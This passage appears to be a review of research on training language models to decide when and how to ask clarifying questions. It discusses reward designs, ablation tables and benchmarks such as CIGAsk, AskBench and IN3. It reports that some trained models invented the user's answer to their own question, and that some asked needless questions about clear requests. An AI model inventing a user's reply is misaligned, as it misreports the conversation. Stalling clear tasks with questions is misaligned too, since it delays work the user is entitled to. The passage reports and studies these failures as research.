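The test also doesn't isolate the quality of the questions, because the trained model replaced the whole doctor, including its confidence judgements and final answers. *ALFA* (2025), which trains models to ask clinical questions, isolates it better by replacing only the model that writes the questions and leaving the abstention and final decision to an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping the questions fixed and replacing only the abstention module would show whether training a model on Twenty Questions improves its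 decisions about when to stop asking.

### Separate rewards for how and when to ask

Li and colleagues designed CIGAsk to teach both how to ask and when to ask. Its training data include clear and unclear requests, and the model may answer without asking. The reward for a conversation has three parts:

reward = F1 of the final answer + 0.3 × gain from each clarifying question + bonus

A frozen copy of the model calculates the realised gain from each reply. The bonus depends on a label that marks the request as clear or unclear.

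| Request | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking therefore earns 0.6 more than not asking if the request is unclear, and 0.3 less if it is clear. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, a request is unclear with probability q. Leaving aside the other parts of the reward, the bonus favours asking when

0.6q > 0.3(1 − q)

which means when q is above one third. A designer who wanted a more reserved model could raise this threshold by increasing the penalty for asking about clear requests.

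The gain doesn't directly favour asking over answering. The model makes five attempts at each request, and the program compares each clarifying question's gain only with the gains of other clarifying questions in those attempts. An attempt without a question gets no credit or penalty from this part of the reward. The model can still learn to ask more often, but only because good questions lead to better final answers.

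Li and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial tables, with and without each reward. All four kept the reward for the final answer. About 16% of PACIFIC questions are unclear. The last column of the table shows how many of the requests the model asked about were really unclear, calculated from that share.

| Rewards added | F1 | Asked when unclear | Asked when clear | Selectivity | Unclear requests among those it asked about |
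|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 5.2 points | 32% |
| Gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 13.5 points | 47% |
| Bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 59.6 points | 47% |
| Gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 points | 39% |

When trained on the gain alone, the model asked questions in response to about twice as many unclear requests as before, with hardly any increase for clear requests. It had learned something about where a question would help, and its few questions were as well placed as those of the version trained on only the bonus. But it still answered five out of six unclear requests without asking.

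The bonus accounts for most of the model's selectivity about when to ask. Adding the expected information gain to the bonus raised the rate of asking by about ten percentage points on both clear and unclear requests, so the model asked more often but wasn't much better at telling them apart. Because clear requests are much more common, the complete version of CIGAsk asked about more clear requests than unclear ones.

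The gain did more to make the questions useful. When Li and colleagues removed the gain but kept the bonus, a 3-billion-parameter model asked about as often as before, but the F1 of its answers after asking fell almost to zero. The bonus had evidently taught this small model to ask without teaching it to benefit from the reply.

Removing the bonus from the 7-billion-parameter model also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In some of these failures, the model wrote a question and then made up the user's answer. In others, it restated the request without asking anything.

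### How far the CIGAsk results extend

Each row of the ablation comes from a single training run, and all the runs used the same random seed. The effect of the bonus on asking is probably too large to be due to chance, and it also appeared when Li and colleagues changed the weight of the bonus. Selectivity was 51 points at a weight of 0.1, 61 at the chosen weight of 0.3, and 60 at 0.5.

The effect on the final answers is less certain. With the weight at 0.1 or 0.5, the full method reached an F1 of only 0.70, below the versions with one of the two rewards. The advantage of combining the rewards may therefore depend on a well-chosen weight or a lucky run.

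Models varied in how often they asked about clear requests. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 9B, it asked about 81.3% of unclear requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. For Zephyr-7B, another open model, the rates were 71.2% and 4.4%.

All of these versions needed a label for every training request. PACIFIC includes these labels, but most collections of user requests don't. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. That would replace the annotators' judgement with the model's uncertainty, which is unreliable when the model confidently assumes one reading.

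Li and colleagues also tested the trained 7-billion-parameter model on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and NQ Open, which it hadn't been trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions. When it had to answer directly, it did slightly better than the original model on both sets, so learning to ask hadn't damaged its ordinary question answering.

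Some of its questions were sensible. For example, when a user wanted to know who won the Oscar for best director "this month", it asked which year they meant.

The low rates show that the model didn't learn to ask for clarification every time, but they don't show that it asked in the right cases, because Li and colleagues didn't report separate rates for clear and unclear questions. NQ Open comes from the same source as AmbigNQ, in which 79% of the questions are ambiguous. If many of the questions in NQ Open are ambiguous too, a model that asks about fewer than one in ten must miss most of them.

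### Telling the model what a question costs

A label treats a request as unclear regardless of how much the user minds being asked. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead state the cost of asking in the prompt. Their assistant can give one answer, give several answers for different readings of the request, or first ask a question. For example, a question about Louisville's national basketball championships could refer to the men's or the women's team. The reward is

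reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

where accuracy is the F1 of the final answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The price of a question, α, is 0, 2 or 20, and β sets the price of each word. If asking would raise the expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worthwhile at a price of 2 but not at 20. This is the value-of-information rule, with accuracy as the payoff.

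The training method first generates many conversations for each request and pair of penalties, varying the user's intended meaning. It then finds the sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, with the highest average reward across those meanings, and fine-tunes the model on the best conversations that follow that sequence. Without the averaging, a lucky guess at the user's meaning would make asking look unnecessary.

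Berant and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B and two sets of questions, PACIFIC and AmbigQA. In AmbigQA, the model answers general-knowledge questions from memory. A third of the AmbigQA requests and half of the PACIFIC requests were clear, so in many training cases the model should usually answer immediately. The table gives rates of asking in percent, averaged over all the penalty settings. The last row gives the rate for the sequence of actions that, in hindsight, would have earned the highest average reward.

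| Method | AmbigQA, unclear | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, unclear | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 66.8 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Training with stated prices | 40.3 | 26.5 | 42.9 | 20.6 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 35.8 | 20.0 | 43.5 | 15.6 |

The training raised selectivity from 2 to 14 points on AmbigQA and from 13 to 22 points on PACIFIC. Both results are much lower than CIGAsk's, but they can't be compared with it directly. If the penalty for asking is high, guessing is often the best choice even when the request is unclear, and if there is no penalty, asking about a clear request does no harm. Even the best choices in hindsight had a selectivity of only 16 points on AmbigQA and 28 on PACIFIC.

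The trained model also adjusted to the penalty for asking. On AmbigQA, it asked in about 55% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 18% at a penalty of 20, and its behaviour changed smoothly at penalties it hadn't seen in training. Models that were only prompted adjusted less reliably. As the penalty rose, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, from 24% to 50%, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash went from 34% down to 22%.

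Asking fewer questions overall is easier than choosing which ones to drop. Berant and colleagues looked at PACIFIC requests where raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best choice. The trained model made the right change in 62% of these cases, and in 45% of such cases on AmbigQA.

### Training only on incomplete requests

Training a model directly on the decision to ask can still fail to teach it to notice when a question is needed, if every example calls for one. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench, a benchmark made by removing important details from exam questions. One shortened question reads "A patient presents with chest pain", without the patient's age or medical history. A list records the missing details, and a simulated user reveals them only if the model asks.

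The training reward uses such a list directly, with no calculation of information gain.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | +1 |
| Gives the right answer on the last turn | +1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Still asks on the last turn | −2 |

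An early answer lowers the reward by 2, even if it is right. This makes sense for the training data because every request in it lacked some information. As in twenty questions, the training included no case where the model should answer without asking first.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward. On AskBench's incomplete questions, its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. After training, 67.9% of its answers came only after it had obtained every missing detail, up from 21.4%, and it rarely kept asking after that point.

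Another test used IN3, a collection of vague and clear tasks for AI agents. The rate of asking rose from 64.7% to 94.1% on vague tasks, but it also rose from 0% to 37.5% on clear ones. Selectivity, the gap between the two rates, fell from 65 to 57 points.

The published percentages all match fractions of 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, so the increase on clear tasks probably comes from only three tasks. But a second model, trained to correct false claims in users' requests, changed in the same way, asking about every vague task and half of the clear ones.

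Zhao and colleagues see the extra questions as a cautious tendency that developers can adjust depending on how undesirable extra questions are. The simplest adjustment would be to include complete requests in the training and reward the model for answering them correctly right away.

### Tests that include clear requests

Hartmann and colleagues didn't test their questioner on a mixture of clear and unclear requests, and neither did Auzina and colleagues in their work on Delta-Belief-RL. Tests with only unclear requests can be hard to interpret. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked on 100 sessions of simulated office tasks that lacked important information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

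Gemini clearly failed to ask when it should have. GPT-5.2 asked more often, but this could be because it was better at noticing when to ask or because it had a general habit of asking. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, by which point it might already have acted on a wrong assumption.

Several benchmarks from 2026 make it possible to distinguish knowing when to ask from asking good questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes household tasks for a simulated robot and removes an object or a destination from half of them, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". Labels mark which tasks are incomplete, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent shouldn't carry out as they stand, including unclear ones, with similar tasks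 on which it should act. Comparing the agent's behavior on an unclear task and its counterpart shows whether the missing detail made it ask.

*Ambig-DS* (2026) uses clear and ambiguous data-science tasks to test how much the prompt's wording affects whether models ask questions. When the prompt encouraged questions, models asked often about both kinds of task. In most of the unnecessary questions, models asked about style, repeated information they already had, or requested help beyond the task. When the prompt discouraged questions, models asked less about both kinds and often silently chose one reading of an ambiguous task.

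The prompt therefore changed how readily the models asked questions without making them much better at detecting ambiguity. Adding the gain to CIGAsk's bonus had a similar effect. A designer who looked only at the unclear requests would have mistaken either change for an improvement in detecting ambiguity.

*CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask according to the value of a clarification and reports results on IN3. Its model asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague tasks and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all tasks. Both figures were the highest in a comparison that included InfoPO, which rewards a question for how much the reply changes the model's next action. Since the model's accuracy was lower overall than on the vague tasks, it must have done worse on the clear ones and asked for clarification on more than 16% of them.
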